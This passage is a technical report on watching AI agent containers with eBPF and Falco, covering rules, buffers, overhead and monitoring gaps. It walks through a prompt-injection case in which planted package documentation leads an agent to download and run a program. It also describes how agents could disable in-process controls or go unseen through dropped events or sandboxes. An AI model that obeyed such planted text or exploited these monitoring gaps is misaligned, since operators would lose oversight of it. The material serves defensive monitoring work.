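# Monitoring processes in AI agent containers with eBPF and Falco: allowlists, anomalous spawns and containment

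## Containers, AI agents and why to watch them from the kernel

Falco is an open-source security tool for Linux that reads the requests programs make to the operating system and raises an alert when one matches a rule. An AI agent is a program in which a language model chooses actions, such as running a command or editing a file, and other software carries them out. Many operators run their agents in containers, which are isolated environments on a machine that other workloads may share. These operators still need to know which programs the agent starts, recognise those that do not belong, and stop them.

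### Processes and privileges

A process is a running program. Almost every process has a parent, the process that created it, and Linux usually starts a new program in two steps. The parent calls fork (or clone, a more general form) to create a copy of itself, called the child. The child then calls execve to load a different program. According to *EXECVE(2)*, the manual page for the call, a successful execve never returns, because the new program overwrites the code and data of the old one. Files and network connections that were open before the call stay open by default, so a shell can take its commands from a network connection that an earlier program set up. The most important event in this report is a spawn, which means a successful call to execve or its close relative execveat.

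When a script's first line names an interpreter, the kernel starts that interpreter and passes it the script's name as an argument. The program that runs is therefore the interpreter, such as Python or bash, regardless of what the script contains.

Fork and execve are system calls, which are requests from a program to the kernel. The kernel is the core of the operating system and controls the hardware and every process. A program has to make a system call to open a file, connect to a network address or start another program. Without system calls, it can still calculate, but it can hardly affect anything outside its own memory.

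The kernel decides whether to grant a request partly by the user ID, a number attached to each process. Processes with user ID 0, known as root, traditionally bypass all of the kernel's permission checks. Since version 2.2, as *capabilities(7)* explains, Linux has divided root's powers into separate capabilities that an administrator can switch on and off individually. For example, CAP_SYS_MODULE permits loading code into the kernel, and CAP_KILL permits sending signals to other users' processes. A process can therefore run as root and still be unable to load a kernel module. The manual's notes for kernel developers call CAP_SYS_ADMIN "the new root" because it covers so many of these powers.

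Privileges can also change when a process spawns another. If a program file has the set-user-ID bit set, the process that runs it takes on the user ID of the file's owner, often root. Setting the no_new_privs attribute on a process beforehand prevents this.

### What a container is, and what it shares

A container is an ordinary process, or a tree of them, to which the kernel applies some extra features. The main one is the namespace, which gives the processes inside it their own view of a machine-wide resource. *namespaces(7)* lists eight types, including those for process IDs, network devices, mounted file systems, user IDs and the hostname. O'Reilly's *Container Isolation* points out that someone who lists the running processes from a shell in a container sees only the container's own. This makes the container look much like a separate machine. A second feature, the cgroup, limits how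 much processor time, memory and disk traffic a group of processes can use.

A container's files come from an image, a package with everything the container needs to run except the kernel. *Understanding the image layers*, from the container software maker Docker, describes an image as a stack of layers, each a fixed set of changes to the files below it. One layer might add basic commands, the next a Python runtime, and the next the application's code. When a container starts, the software presents the stack as one file system and adds a new writable directory for that container alone. Anything installed later goes into this directory and doesn't change the image.

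The bulletin *NIST Guidance on Application Container Security* (Chandramouli, Souppaya and Scarfone, 2017) advises that an image should hold only the executables and libraries its application requires. It also says that operators deploy and replace containers but do not alter them while they are running. When operators work this way, a program that was absent from the image is a warning sign in itself. AI agents make this approach harder to apply because their work often involves installing packages or writing and running scripts.

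All the containers on a machine share its kernel, while a virtual machine has its own kernel in a separate region of memory. O'Reilly's *Working with Docker Containers* contrasts the very strong isolation of virtual machines with that of containers, which depends entirely on one kernel. A flaw in that kernel may let a process escape from its container into the host, the underlying machine. The shared kernel also makes monitoring easier, because it receives every system call from every container, and one tool on the host can record them all without anyone installing anything in the containers.

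### The agent loop

An agent works in a loop. The model receives the user's request and replies with a tool call, which requests an action. The harness, the software between the model and its tools, carries out the action and returns the result to the model, which then requests another action or gives its final answer. Hernández and Lo Prete (2026), in *AI coding agents are running on your machines*, traced the system calls behind this loop in three coding agents, Claude Code, Gemini CLI and Codex CLI. In each, the harness handled a command by starting a short-lived shell, collecting its output and returning it to the model. A single reply to the developer could involve dozens of process spawns.

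Prompt injection means planting instructions in material that an agent will read, such as a code comment or a software package's documentation. The model receives this material in the same stream of text as the user's request and cannot reliably tell the two apart, so it may follow the planted instructions as if the user had given them.

Suppose a developer asks an agent to repair a failing test. The harness starts bash, bash starts Python, and the test suite starts git to inspect the project's history. Later the agent reads a package's documentation, which contains a planted instruction to run a "setup check". The harness starts bash again, and this time bash starts a download tool, which fetches a program that runs a moment later. Nobody had to break into the container, because the operator had already given the agent the right to run code, which it needed to repair the test.

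That makes the usual alarms much less useful. According to Falco's documentation, its default rules check for the running of shells such as bash. In a container that only serves web pages, a shell is a good reason to alert someone immediately. In an agent container, meaning one where an agent or its tools run commands, the harness may start a shell every few seconds. The defender has to judge which code is unexpected, and the best evidence is the program's name together with its process lineage, the chain of parents back to the container's first process. A process allowlist records that judgement by listing the programs that the container should start, preferably with the parents that may start them. A spawn that matches no entry is anomalous.

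It is debatable whether anyone can write such a list for an agent. Hernández and Lo Prete doubt that the usual baselines carry over, because an agent's actions are determined by its prompt, which changes with every session. They compare agents to people at a keyboard, and they built their own rules around a few specific things that should never happen, such as an outside process reading an agent's stored credentials. But their research covers developers' laptops as well as servers, and a laptop is close to the worst case for an allowlist. A container built for one kind of task starts from an image whose programs an operator can list, and its agent may legitimately start a narrower range of programs than an agent on a laptop, though still a wider range than a database.

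### Three places to observe

An operator can observe an agent in its own log, at the harness or in the kernel.

| Place | What it records | What it misses | Who could tamper with it |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent's log | Prompts, replies and the steps that the application reports | Programs that a command starts in turn | Any process that can write to the log or change the agent's code |
| The harness | Each tool call, before it runs | What the command does once it is running | Any process with the same user's rights, if the harness runs in the agent container |
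| The kernel | System calls of every process, whoever started it | The reason for the action | A process that controls the host's kernel or the monitoring tool |

Cui, Gu and colleagues (2026) compared application logging with kernel-level monitoring using *Agent-Warden*, a prototype that records how processes and files influence one another. Their test agent started a script that wrote a temporary file and renamed it. Another script on the host, which the agent had not started, later read the renamed file. Langfuse, a widely used tool for tracing AI applications, recorded the steps inside the agent application but did not link the agent to the second script. *Agent-Warden* reconstructed the whole chain in all 120 runs, on two types of processor, and slowed the workload by 0.2 to 3.5 percent.

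The researchers wrote the test scenario themselves and knew what chain to expect, so the result is evidence of coverage but doesn't measure how well anyone could distinguish an attack from ordinary work. The result also isn't a general judgment of Langfuse, which can follow work across several programs if each passes on a shared identifier. A program that an agent downloads mid-task will not pass one on. Cui and colleagues also point to scripts that finish within milliseconds, before an application-level monitor next checks, and to child processes that detach from their parents.

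The harness has the advantage of handling the action before it happens. In May 2026 the Falco project introduced Prempti, which intercepts a coding agent's tool calls, tests each against a set of rules and returns a verdict to allow it, deny it or ask the user. This kind of check is based on the command as the model wrote it. If the command runs a project's build script, the check has the script's name but little information about the forty programs the script may start.

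Where a control runs matters as well as what it covers. Hernández and Lo Prete argue that safety controls inside the agent's own process offer limited protection, because a manipulated agent may be able to switch them off. Both write for Sysdig, which sells kernel-level monitoring and benefits from this conclusion, but the reasoning holds up because a control with the same privileges as the agent is within the agent's reach. The argument is weaker when the harness runs outside the container and only the tools run inside, because a misbehaving command then can't reach the harness's records.

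Kernel records are also incomplete because they don't show why a command ran, and no engineering in the kernel can fix that. A command that deletes a directory produces the same system calls whether the user requested it or a planted comment prompted the agent to run it. A kernel event shows that a process started, along with its arguments and parent, but the request behind it exists only in the agent's log and the harness. The three kinds of record are therefore most useful together, with the kernel's serving as a check on the other two.

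### eBPF and Falco

Before eBPF, anyone who wanted to add monitoring to the Linux kernel had to get a change accepted into the kernel or write a kernel module, and a faulty module can corrupt the whole system. eBPF lets an administrator load small programs into a running kernel, which executes them whenever a chosen event occurs. The name comes from the Berkeley Packet Filter, an earlier facility for filtering network traffic, although the developers no longer treat "eBPF" as an abbreviation.

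An eBPF program attaches to a hook, a point in the kernel such as the entry to or exit from a system call. Before the program can run, the kernel's verifier examines every path through it. The verifier rejects the program unless it can establish that the program always finishes, never reads memory outside its bounds and stays within a complexity limit. The kernel then translates an accepted program into the processor's own instructions, so it runs about as fast as the rest of the kernel. The program keeps information between events, and shares it with software outside the kernel, in data structures called maps. One common type is the ring buffer, a queue that the program fills and a monitoring tool empties.

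*eBPF Documentation* describes the verifier as a safety tool. It does not check what a program is for, so a harmful program can pass if it finishes on time and stays within its memory bounds. The protection against such programs is that, in the usual configuration, only root or a process with the capability CAP_BPF or CAP_SYS_ADMIN may load eBPF programs. An agent container that holds either capability, or CAP_SYS_MODULE, could interfere with the tool that monitors it, and agents seldom need any of the three.

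Falco collects its events through a kernel component called the driver, which is an eBPF program by default. Sysdig created Falco and open-sourced it in 2016. Two years later it became the first runtime security project in the entry programme of the Cloud Native Computing Foundation (CNCF), the body that oversees Kubernetes and much other software for running containers. On 29 February 2024 Falco reached graduation, the foundation's highest level of maturity, which required an outside security audit (CNCF, 2024). Sysdig (2026) reports more than 200 million downloads. In late November 2026 the newest release on the Falco project's list was version 0.45.2.

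### Detection and prevention

Falco detects and reports system calls but does not block them, so by the time an alert appears the program is already running. Other mechanisms can prevent actions. Seccomp, a kernel feature, filters the system calls that a process may make. Linux Security Modules attach a policy to processes and files and refuse whatever the policy does not allow. A virtual machine puts a second kernel between the workload and the host.

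The most dangerous system calls should be blocked, not just reported in an alert. Chandramouli and colleagues recommend a list of forbidden system calls for each container, including those that load kernel modules, reboot the host or mount file systems, and an agent rarely needs any of these. Spawns are harder to block selectively. According to the Linux kernel documentation's *Seccomp BPF (SECure COMPuting with filters)*, a seccomp filter can examine the arguments of a call but cannot follow pointers, the memory addresses through which programs pass longer data. An execve call passes the program's name through such a pointer, so a seccomp filter can block all spawns or allow all of them, but it cannot allow Python while blocking a download tool.

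Security modules can make that distinction, but a wrong entry in a blocking policy breaks the agent's work, while a wrong entry in a detection rule wastes a few minutes of someone's time. Because an agent's workload is so changeable, this is a strong reason to begin with detection and block only what has proved safe to block. Virtual machines offer the best isolation, but a Falco driver on the host does not record the system calls of programs inside them, because those calls go to the guest's own kernel. An operator who wants both this isolation and monitoring has to run the monitoring inside the guest, closer to the agent.

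### The threat model

The defender's assumptions here are close to those of Cui and colleagues. The hardware, the host's kernel and the software that loads the monitoring program are trusted at the start. Everything in the agent container is untrusted, including the commands the model requests, the packages it downloads, and the harness if it runs there. An agent may do harm because planted text misled it or because it pursued its task recklessly. An intruder may also get in through the agent or a flaw in one of its tools. The kernel events can be identical in all of these cases, and the first steps of containment can begin before anyone knows which it was.

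The qualifier "at the start" matters because an intruder who escapes from the container and takes control of the kernel can stop the monitoring or falsify its reports. Events recorded on that machine afterwards can't be trusted. Detecting the intrusion then depends on earlier events and on whether the alerts they raised had already been sent off the machine.

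## How Falco turns a system call into an event

In the earlier example, a planted instruction led an agent to start bash, which then started a download tool with a single execve call. Before Falco can raise an alert, a record of that call has to pass through a kernel hook, an eBPF program, a buffer, two software libraries and the rule engine. Information can be lost at each stage, and some losses are much easier to notice than others.

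### The path of one execve

Falco's driver attaches to tracepoints, which are permanent hooks that kernel developers have placed in the kernel's code for monitoring tools. The important tracepoint for a spawn fires as the kernel finishes handling the call. If an execve succeeds, this happens just before the new program begins. The outcome is available by then, so Falco can distinguish a program that started from one that the kernel could not find or refused to run.

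The tracepoint fires for every system call on the machine, so the eBPF program first checks whether Falco is set to capture this kind of call, and stops if not. Otherwise it assembles an event in the format that Falco's *Kernel Events* describes. A 26-byte header holds the time in nanoseconds, the thread's ID, and the event's length, type and number of parameters. The length of each parameter follows, and then the parameters themselves. For execve these include the return value, the program's name and arguments, the IDs of the process and its parent, the user ID and the cgroup. The probe copies only a limited amount of text, so it cuts off the end of a very long argument list.

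Leaving even one field out of an event can weaken a rule. Falco 0.42 stopped recording the path passed to execve, which may be a symbolic link to a file with a different name. The change was inadvertent, according to the release notes for version 0.43, which restored the field.

The eBPF program then writes the event to a ring buffer for Falco's main process to read. If the buffer has no room, the program discards the event and adds one to a counter. The system call still proceeds, so the download tool starts whether or not Falco receives the event.

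Two of Falco's libraries process the event next. According to their README, libscap manages the data that the driver captures, and libsinsp builds on it. The event contains the parent's process ID but not the whole lineage. Falco finds the lineage in its process table, which it updates from events. A clone adds an entry, an execve changes the entry's program, and an exit removes the entry. The table also holds each process's open files and connections. An alert about the download tool can therefore name bash, the harness above it and every other ancestor.

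Falco also works out the container's ID from the cgroup and gets its name and image from the container runtime, the software (such as Docker or containerd) that creates containers. In older versions, these details sometimes arrived too late. *Introducing Falco 0.41.0* (Di Pierro) describes a replacement plugin that listens for each container to be created. A container is created well before it starts, so the developers expect the details to be ready before its first process runs. This matters for platforms that create a new container for every agent task, because a rule that applies only to agent images can't match an event that has no image name.

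Finally, the rule engine compares the event with the conditions in its rules and issues an alert if one matches.

| Stage | What Falco copies or adds | What can go missing |
|---|---|---|
| eBPF program | Result, arguments, process and user IDs, cgroup | Calls outside the selected set, and the end of long argument lists |
| Ring buffer | The complete event | The complete event, if the buffer is full |
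| libscap and libsinsp | Lineage, open files and connections | Lineage, if an earlier event never arrived or the process table is full |
| Container plugin | Container name and image | Both, if the runtime does not supply them in time |
| Rule engine | The alert | The event, unless a rule matches it or Falco is making a recording |

Until version 0.42, Falco produced two events for each system call, one on entry and one on exit. The project's proposal *disable support for syscall enter events* (2024) argued that the exit event could hold every parameter as well as the result, so the entry events doubled the work for no benefit. The project reported that the change nearly halved the number of events, cut Falco's own CPU use by up to 30 percent and improved the performance of monitored programs by up to 20 percent. The CPU and performance gains on an ordinary node may be much smaller. The probe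 still records the arguments of a few calls on entry to protect against tampering, but it no longer sends them as separate events. Operators should check old custom rules for conditions that select entry events, because from version 0.42 these match nothing, although Falco logs a warning.

### The modern eBPF probe and the kernel module

A monitoring program in the kernel has to read the kernel's data structures, whose layout changes between versions. Falco's first eBPF driver, the legacy probe, needed a separate build for each kernel. Its replacement, the modern eBPF probe, uses a method called "compile once, run everywhere". The kernel provides a description of its data structures in a format called BTF, and a library uses this to correct the memory positions in the probe as it loads. One compiled probe therefore works on many kernels. Falco's executable includes the modern probe, so the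 operator doesn't have to download or build it.

The modern probe needs a kernel with both BTF and the BPF ring buffer. Kernels from version 5.8 onward usually have both, and some distributions have added them to older kernels. Since version 0.35, Falco has tested for these features instead of checking the kernel version number, according to Terzolo and Jiménez Miras in *Modern eBPF probe is ready to shine*.

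The design proposal *modern bpf probe* (2022) explains the choice of the ring buffer. Each buffer of the older type belonged to a single processor, so an operator had to reserve enough memory for a rare burst on every processor or accept losing some events. Several processors can share a ring buffer, so a burst on one can use space the others leave free. According to the proposal, however, processors may compete to write to a shared buffer when the event rate is very high.

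The alternative is a kernel module, which works on Linux 3.10 and later but must be built for the exact kernel. The verifier does not check the module, and it has caused crashes, including one, fixed in Falco 0.41, that occurred when a processor was enabled on a running system. Prebuilt modules can also lag behind a release. When version 0.44 came out on 26 May 2026, the project was still building them and expected this to take a couple of days, though operators could build their own in the meantime (Falco, 2026). *A Study of Kernel Telemetry Options for Security-Oriented Provenance* (Houssel, Levillain and colleagues, 2026) compares five ways of collecting kernel events and concludes that only eBPF fully meets its criteria for efficiency, visibility and safety.

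The modern probe is the better choice wherever the kernel supports it. Version 0.44 removed the legacy probe, so a host whose kernel lacks the necessary features must now use the module or upgrade. On Kubernetes, the official installation package can choose the driver for each machine if the operator sets it to "auto" (Douglas, 2024).

### Permissions and placement

Each machine needs only one Falco instance for all its containers. On Kubernetes, Falco usually runs as a DaemonSet, which places one copy on every machine (node) in the cluster.

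The instance needs considerable privileges. An older edition of Falco's *Kernel Events* explains why the modern probe requires each capability. On kernel 5.8 and later, CAP_BPF and CAP_PERFMON let Falco load and attach its eBPF programs, while older kernels require the much broader CAP_SYS_ADMIN. CAP_SYS_RESOURCE lets Falco raise the limit on locked memory, which by default is too low for even a simple eBPF program. CAP_SYS_PTRACE lets it read details of other processes, such as their environment variables. The kernel module instead requires full privileges.

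Falco's own container is therefore a valuable target. In Terzolo and Jiménez Miras's example, the container also has access to Docker's control socket, through which a process could start a new container with full control of the host. An operator should give Falco only the sockets and capabilities it uses, keep its configuration and rules where no agent can write to them, and never run a harness or tool in the same container. Di Pierro explains that, to harden the probe, Falco has stored its sensitive settings in dedicated maps since version 0.41, where it would be harder for other privileged processes to alter them unnoticed.

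### Which system calls Falco collects

By default, Falco collects the system calls named in its enabled rules, along with a fixed set that it needs for its process table. A setting called repair reduces that set to the minimum. Falco's troubleshooting guide gives an example with a single rule about spawns, which names only execve and execveat. With repair on, Falco adds sixteen entries, including clone, fork, chdir, setuid and process exit. Without these, it would record that a program had started but often record the wrong parent, user or working directory.

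Operators can also write the list of system calls by hand. The documentation warns that a mistake may produce incomplete logs, and the `repair` setting is safer for most operators. Falco can also collect every system call, including frequent ones such as `write`, but this is rarely sensible.

Falco's load on an agent node depends heavily on whether it collects file openings. Python may open hundreds of files as it starts, and a test suite can start Python many times. If even one enabled rule covers reading a credential file, Falco has to collect every file opening by every process on the node, because it applies the rule's conditions only after the events have left the kernel. Dropping all such rules greatly reduces the load, but a program on the allowlist could then read credentials without causing an alert. A reasonable approach is to keep the credential rules, measure the load, and drop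 them only if Falco is losing spawn events and larger buffers don't help.

### What the monitoring costs

The proposal to remove entry events included a test of how the selection of system calls affects the monitored program. The test ran Redis, a database that makes many small system calls, on a cloud machine with eight processors. Without a probe, Redis handled about 64,500 requests per second.

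| Calls traced | Requests per second | Reduction |
|---|---|---|
| None that Redis made | 56,700 | 12% |
| Two frequent calls | 48,400 | 25% |
| Nearly all | 41,900 | 35% |

The first row shows that the probe slows system calls even when it discards every event. It ran on the entry and exit of every call and took 64 nanoseconds each time on average, compared with 349 when nearly all calls were selected. The test was close to a worst case because Redis was producing over a million events per second and entry events had not yet been removed. An agent spends much of its time waiting for a model's reply, so its average slowdown should be far smaller. Builds and test suites could still slow down noticeably.

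Houssel and colleagues measured the overhead of small eBPF programs they wrote, using a 24-core machine. In a test with 50,000 short processes, attaching to the entry tracepoint of the calls that create processes added 1.22 percent to CPU time. In a test that created 50,000 files, monitoring added 8.63 percent. Their programs recorded only five basic fields, so Falco will use more CPU time, but the gap between the tests is further evidence that monitoring processes takes much less CPU time than monitoring files. A research monitor, *BEACON* (2025), reduced the throughput of web servers and databases by 5.6 percent on average.

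In *Comparative Analysis of eBPF-Based Runtime Security Monitoring Tools*, Syairozi and Arizal measured Falco's resource use on a Kubernetes cluster of three nodes, each with two processors and 4 GB of memory. They added up the usage of everything in Falco's namespace (here a Kubernetes grouping, not the kernel feature). With no attack under way, Falco used 431.5 millicores, about 43 percent of one processor core, and 397 MB of memory. Two similar tools, Tetragon and Tracee, used much less CPU (6.5 and 91.6 millicores) but more memory (635 and 573 MB). Falco's CPU use rose by only two millicores during simulated attacks.

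The paper does not give a Falco version, and resource use on a nearly idle cluster is a poor guide to that on a node full of working agents. According to Falco's documentation, its resource use depends directly on how many system calls the host's applications make. Before deciding how much capacity to reserve, operators should run their agents' heaviest normal task on a test node, with Falco off and then on.

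Other containers on the node also add to the monitoring overhead. Houssel and colleagues compared a program that ran only for one container's cgroup with one that collected events from every container and filtered them later. In the test with short processes, the first added 0.45 percent to CPU time and the second added 1.66 percent. They found that Sysdig's open-source tool, which shares its libraries with Falco, filters by container at the later stage. A busy database on the same node can therefore use capacity that Falco needs to monitor the agents. Falco's developers say that moving all the filtering into the kernel is not a simple fix, because it would slow the monitored applications and the kernel has only the raw arguments. Running agents on their own nodes avoids much of the problem.

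### Dropped events and the process table

A ring buffer fills up when events arrive faster than Falco reads them. Many processors can produce events at once, but a single thread in Falco handles the main stream. Slow rules and plugins make the buffer fill faster because Falco takes longer to process each event. Version 0.44 prepared Falco for multiple threads but did not enable them.

In the Redis test with nearly all calls selected, the reading program received all but eight of 419 million events, at about 200,000 per second per processor. Falco's troubleshooting guide warns that keeping up may become difficult above 3,000 per second per processor, though its developers collected that figure from users and advise taking it "with a grain of salt". The figures probably differ because the program in the Redis test only received and counted events, while Falco also has to update its process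 table and evaluate rules. The bottleneck is therefore usually the work done after events leave the buffer, so simplifying rules or selecting fewer calls may help more than adding memory.

In the 2023 study *Auditing Frameworks Need Resource Isolation*, Sysdig lost more than 98 percent of events under extreme load on 32-core machines. Houssel and colleagues also found considerable loss among general monitoring tools that trace many system calls. But in their tests, a research recorder called eAudit lost no events while tracing 81 calls, partly because it wrote a compact stream of raw events and left the analysis for later.

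The damage depends on which event is lost. If Falco loses the execve of the download tool, no spawn rule can match the tool. The process table also still lists the process as bash, so if the tool connects to the internet, the alert may name bash instead. If the clone is lost, the new process has no entry in the table and Falco has to look it up. A lost exit leaves an old entry behind, and since Linux reuses process IDs, a later process could appear with the wrong ancestors. A single missing connect call breaks the chain between a suspicious download and its destination, according to *WOOTdroid* (2026), which describes a tracing system for Android.

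Falco can repair part of the table by looking up running processes, which it does when it starts and when it later finds an entry missing or out of date. It used to read this information from text files in /proc, a directory through which Linux exposes information about processes. Version 0.44 added a faster method, in which the modern probe uses BPF iterators to go through the kernel's list of processes and open files. Neither method can recover a process that has already ended, and filling in a missing entry does not recreate the lost spawn event. If the spawn event for a short-lived program is lost, Falco may therefore never raise the alert or add the program to the table.

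Falco checks its drop counters every second. It can ignore a loss, log it, send an alert or exit. For agent nodes, logging and alerting are the sensible choice, because exiting would turn a brief gap into a longer one. Falco can also publish its counters at regular intervals, and these are the most useful for monitoring spawns:

| Metric | What it measures | What to do if it rises |
|---|---|---|
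| scap.evts_rate_sec divided by falco.host_num_cpus | Events per second per processor | Find the busy workload and review the selected calls |
| scap.n_drops_buffer_total | Events lost to full buffers | Collect fewer calls, simplify rules or enlarge the buffers |
| scap.n_drops_buffer_execve_exit | Lost spawns | Treat the period as a gap in monitoring |
| scap.n_drops_buffer_clone_fork_exit | Lost process creations | Treat lineage from that period as unreliable |
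| n_drops_full_threadtable | Entries that did not fit in the process table | Raise thread_table_size |

The guide's sample readings come from a 96-processor machine that produced about 93,500 events per second, or 974 per processor, with no drops. The guide accepts a loss of 1 to 2 percent of events on the busiest servers, which is too lenient for agent containers if the lost events include spawns. Drops also come in clusters, so a low daily average may include ten seconds in which nearly all events were lost. After any loss of spawns, the operator should list the processes still running in the node's agent containers and compare them with the allowlist.

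### Sizing the buffers

The modern probe creates one buffer for every two processors by default, each of 8 MB. Operators can set the size between 1 and 512 MB and can change how many processors share a buffer. The time before a buffer overflows is its size divided by the rate at which the backlog grows:

time to fill = buffer size ÷ ((events arriving per second − events read per second) × bytes per event)

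Suppose a test suite on two processors produces 60,000 events per second, Falco reads 20,000 per second from their shared buffer, and an event averages 200 bytes. The average in the Redis test was 32 to 58 bytes, but execve events are larger because they contain arguments and environment variables. The backlog grows by 40,000 events, or 8 MB, every second. An 8 MB buffer fills in one second, after which Falco loses two of every three events.

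A 32 MB buffer takes four seconds to fill, so no events are lost in a three-second burst. At the end of that burst, the buffer holds 24 MB of unread events. Falco needs six seconds to clear them at 4 MB per second, so an alert about the last spawn arrives six seconds late. If the test suite runs for a minute, even the larger buffer overflows. If three quarters of the events are file openings and the operator stops collecting them, only 15,000 events per second remain. Falco can read them all, and the original 8 MB buffer is enough.

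Larger buffers are therefore suited to short bursts, while a sustained overload calls for fewer events or faster processing. They also take up memory permanently: a node with 32 processors and the default settings reserves 128 MB, and 512 MB if each buffer grows to 32 MB. For large machines, Falco suggests trying size presets 6 or 7, which stand for 32 and 64 MB, with four or six processors to each buffer. A starting configuration for a smaller agent node might look like this:

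```yaml
engine:
  kind: modern_ebpf
  modern_ebpf:
    buf_size_preset: 6        # 32 MB per buffer
    cpus_for_each_buffer: 2
base_syscalls:
  custom_set: []
  repair: true
syscall_event_drops:
  threshold: 0                # report any loss
  actions: [log, alert]
metrics:
  enabled: true
  interval: 1m
  output_rule: true
  kernel_event_counters_enabled: true
```

### Agents in gVisor or a microVM

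Stronger isolation reduces what Falco can observe from the host. A microVM, for example, is a small, fast-starting virtual machine that often runs just one task. As with any virtual machine, Falco on the host can observe only the process that runs the microVM and that process's own use of files and the network.

gVisor, a sandbox developed by Google, has a similar effect without necessarily using a virtual machine. It handles most of a program's system calls itself and makes a much smaller set of calls to the host's kernel. An agent can start a program inside the sandbox without causing a matching execve on the host. Falco used to have a separate engine that received events from gVisor directly. The project deprecated this in version 0.43, on the grounds that few people seemed to use it, gVisor did not supply all the necessary information, and the engine made Falco harder to build and maintain.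 Version 0.44 removed it.

For a microVM, the most complete remedy is to run Falco in the guest. The guest's kernel must then include BTF and the BPF ring buffer, which a kernel trimmed for size may lack. Each microVM also needs memory for its own sensor, which adds up quickly on a host with dozens of them. The sensor also depends on a kernel that the agent's programs can call directly. Running the agent as an unprivileged container within the guest partly isolates it from the sensor, and Falco should send its alerts out of the guest immediately.

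An operator using gVisor could collect the events that the sandbox still exposes about itself and pass them to Falco through a custom plugin. Someone would have to write and maintain that plugin, and Falco would still lack any information that gVisor doesn't provide.

Monitoring from the host is still worthwhile in both cases. The process that runs a microVM has a narrow job and should rarely start another program, so its allowlist can be very short and an unexpected spawn from it is a serious warning. The host can also record which addresses the virtual machine contacts, and a harness outside the sandbox can log each tool call.

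The choice depends on what the operator most needs to protect. If agents run code from strangers on a shared machine, a separate kernel is probably worth the lost detail because it protects everyone else on the host. But it does little to protect credentials that are already inside the sandbox. An agent that holds valuable credentials needs a sensor in the guest or, better, credentials with a narrower scope.

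### Blind spots and silent sensors

Any sensor based on system calls can miss actions or record them only partially, so operators should plan for these gaps. The most direct remedy is to use a seccomp filter to block system calls the agent does not use, which leaves fewer kinds of activity to monitor. *BEACON* automates part of this work by observing a running container and producing a policy of allowed system calls. An operator can do the same on a smaller scale by running the agent's usual tasks in a test environment, blocking the system calls those tasks never needed, and running the tasks again to see what breaks.

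A sensor deeper in the kernel can also supplement Falco. The kernel's security-module hooks run after the kernel has made its own copy of a call's arguments, and Houssel and colleagues found these hooks more resistant to tampering than system call tracing. Falco's 2024 proposal named internal hooks as a long-term goal, but Falco's drivers then supported only tracepoints.

The sensor can also stop altogether, often for ordinary reasons. Falco 0.44 won't start if its configuration still refers to the legacy probe or the gVisor engine, and it can't work with a driver from version 0.43. An earlier version of its container plugin crashed on nodes with a particular release of containerd, which caused Falco to restart repeatedly. In each case the node may send no alerts, and judging by alerts alone, it looks the same as a node where nothing is wrong.

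The metrics in the configuration above can serve as a heartbeat. Falco sends a snapshot every minute, and a system on another machine raises an alert if one is overdue. A snapshot proves only that Falco is running and can send messages, so operators should also test the whole path. A scheduled job can run a harmless program with a distinctive name in a test container on each node, and a Falco rule can match that name. If the expected alert does not arrive, something between the kernel and the alerting system has failed. The Falco project's event-generator tool can run such tests and check that the right rule fired.

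The operator also needs to decide in advance how to handle the agents on a node whose Falco heartbeats stop. A cautious policy is to send the node no new agent tasks after the first missed heartbeat, and to pause or move its existing tasks if Falco has not recovered within a few minutes.

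## How Falco rules match spawns, privilege changes and sockets

A Falco rule is a text-file entry that describes which events should raise an alert. An event that matches none of the loaded rules produces no alert, even if every earlier stage worked.

### The parts of a rule

Rule files use YAML, a plain-text format for structured data. This example raises an alert when a shell in an agent container starts a download tool:

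```yaml
- list: shells
  items: [bash, sh, dash]

- macro: agent_container
  condition: container.image.repository = "registry.example.com/agent"

- rule: Download tool started by shell
  desc: A shell in an agent container starts curl or wget.
  condition: >
    evt.type in (execve, execveat) and evt.res = SUCCESS
    and agent_container
    and proc.name in (curl, wget)
    and proc.pname in (shells)
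  output: >
    Download tool in agent container | command=%proc.cmdline
    path=%proc.exepath parent=%proc.pname container=%container.id
  priority: WARNING
  source: syscall
  tags: [container, process, agent]
```

A rule's condition decides whether the rule matches. Falco's *Condition Syntax* describes it as a series of comparisons connected by `and`, `or` and `not`. Each comparison has an event field on the left, an operator, and usually a fixed value on the right, though the right side can also be another field written inside `val()`. The release notes for Falco 0.38 include an example that detects a process deleting its own executable by comparing the program's path with the path of the file being deleted.

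The output is the text of the alert, in which Falco replaces each field name after a percent sign with that field's value. According to Falco's *Supported Fields for Conditions and Outputs*, alerts in JSON format also carry these fields separately, so a response program can read the container's ID without parsing the text. The output should include everything an investigator might need, because a short-lived process may exit before anyone can inspect it.

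The priority is a severity label, from DEBUG up to EMERGENCY. It does not affect whether the rule matches, although operators can tell Falco not to load rules below a chosen level. The source is the event stream the rule applies to. System calls are the default, and plugins can add others, such as Kubernetes audit logs. Tags let operators switch groups of rules on or off.

A list is a named set of values and a macro is a named piece of a condition. Several rules can share them, so an operator who adds a second agent image only has to edit one line. A mistake in that line also affects every rule that uses it.

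Until recently, Falco ignored keywords it did not recognise in a rule. Someone who typed `exception` instead of `exceptions` got a rule with no exceptions and no error message. Falco 0.44 refuses to load such a rule, so a rules file that used to load may fail after an upgrade.

### One rule, two events

Suppose the harness is a program called `node` and an agent follows a planted instruction to download a file. The model requests three commands to download the file, make it executable and run it. Bash forks a child for the download, and the child calls execve to load curl.

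In the other case, the model's command contains only the download. When bash has just one command to run, it usually skips the fork and calls execve itself. The bash process becomes curl, and its parent is the harness.

| Clause | Download, then two more commands | Download only |
|---|---|---|
| `evt.type in (execve, execveat)` | True | True |
| `evt.res = SUCCESS` | True | True |
| `agent_container` | True | True |
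| `proc.name in (curl, wget)` | True (curl) | True (curl) |
| `proc.pname in (shells)` | True (bash) | False (node) |
| Result | Alert | No alert |

The download is the same in both cases, but the rule misses the second. Looking further up the lineage would not help, because bash is no longer in it. The operator could add `node` to the permitted values in the last clause, or remove the clause if any download tool in this container should trigger an alert. Mistakes like this are hard to find by reading a rule, but the event-generator released with Falco 0.44 can run a chain of processes described in a file, so both cases could become permanent tests.

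Clause order also affects performance, because Falco groups rules by event type. A rule that starts with `evt.type` runs only for the event types it names. If a rule has no such restriction, Falco warns that it will run for every event type, which significantly reduces performance.

The `evt.res` test is there because a failed execve leaves the old program in place, so the fields that begin with `proc.` still describe the caller rather than the new program, as they would after a successful call. Many rules start with the `spawned_process` macro, and an older definition of it in Falco's documentation tests only that execve has returned. A rule that combined this definition with `proc.name = bash` could report a new shell whenever bash tried to start a program that didn't exist.

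The same definition contains `evt.dir = <`, which used to select the exit event. Since version 0.42 this test has been true for every event, so it has no effect. Operators should delete it from their own rules, because any rule containing `evt.dir` will cause a loading error once the developers remove the field.

### What each field can establish

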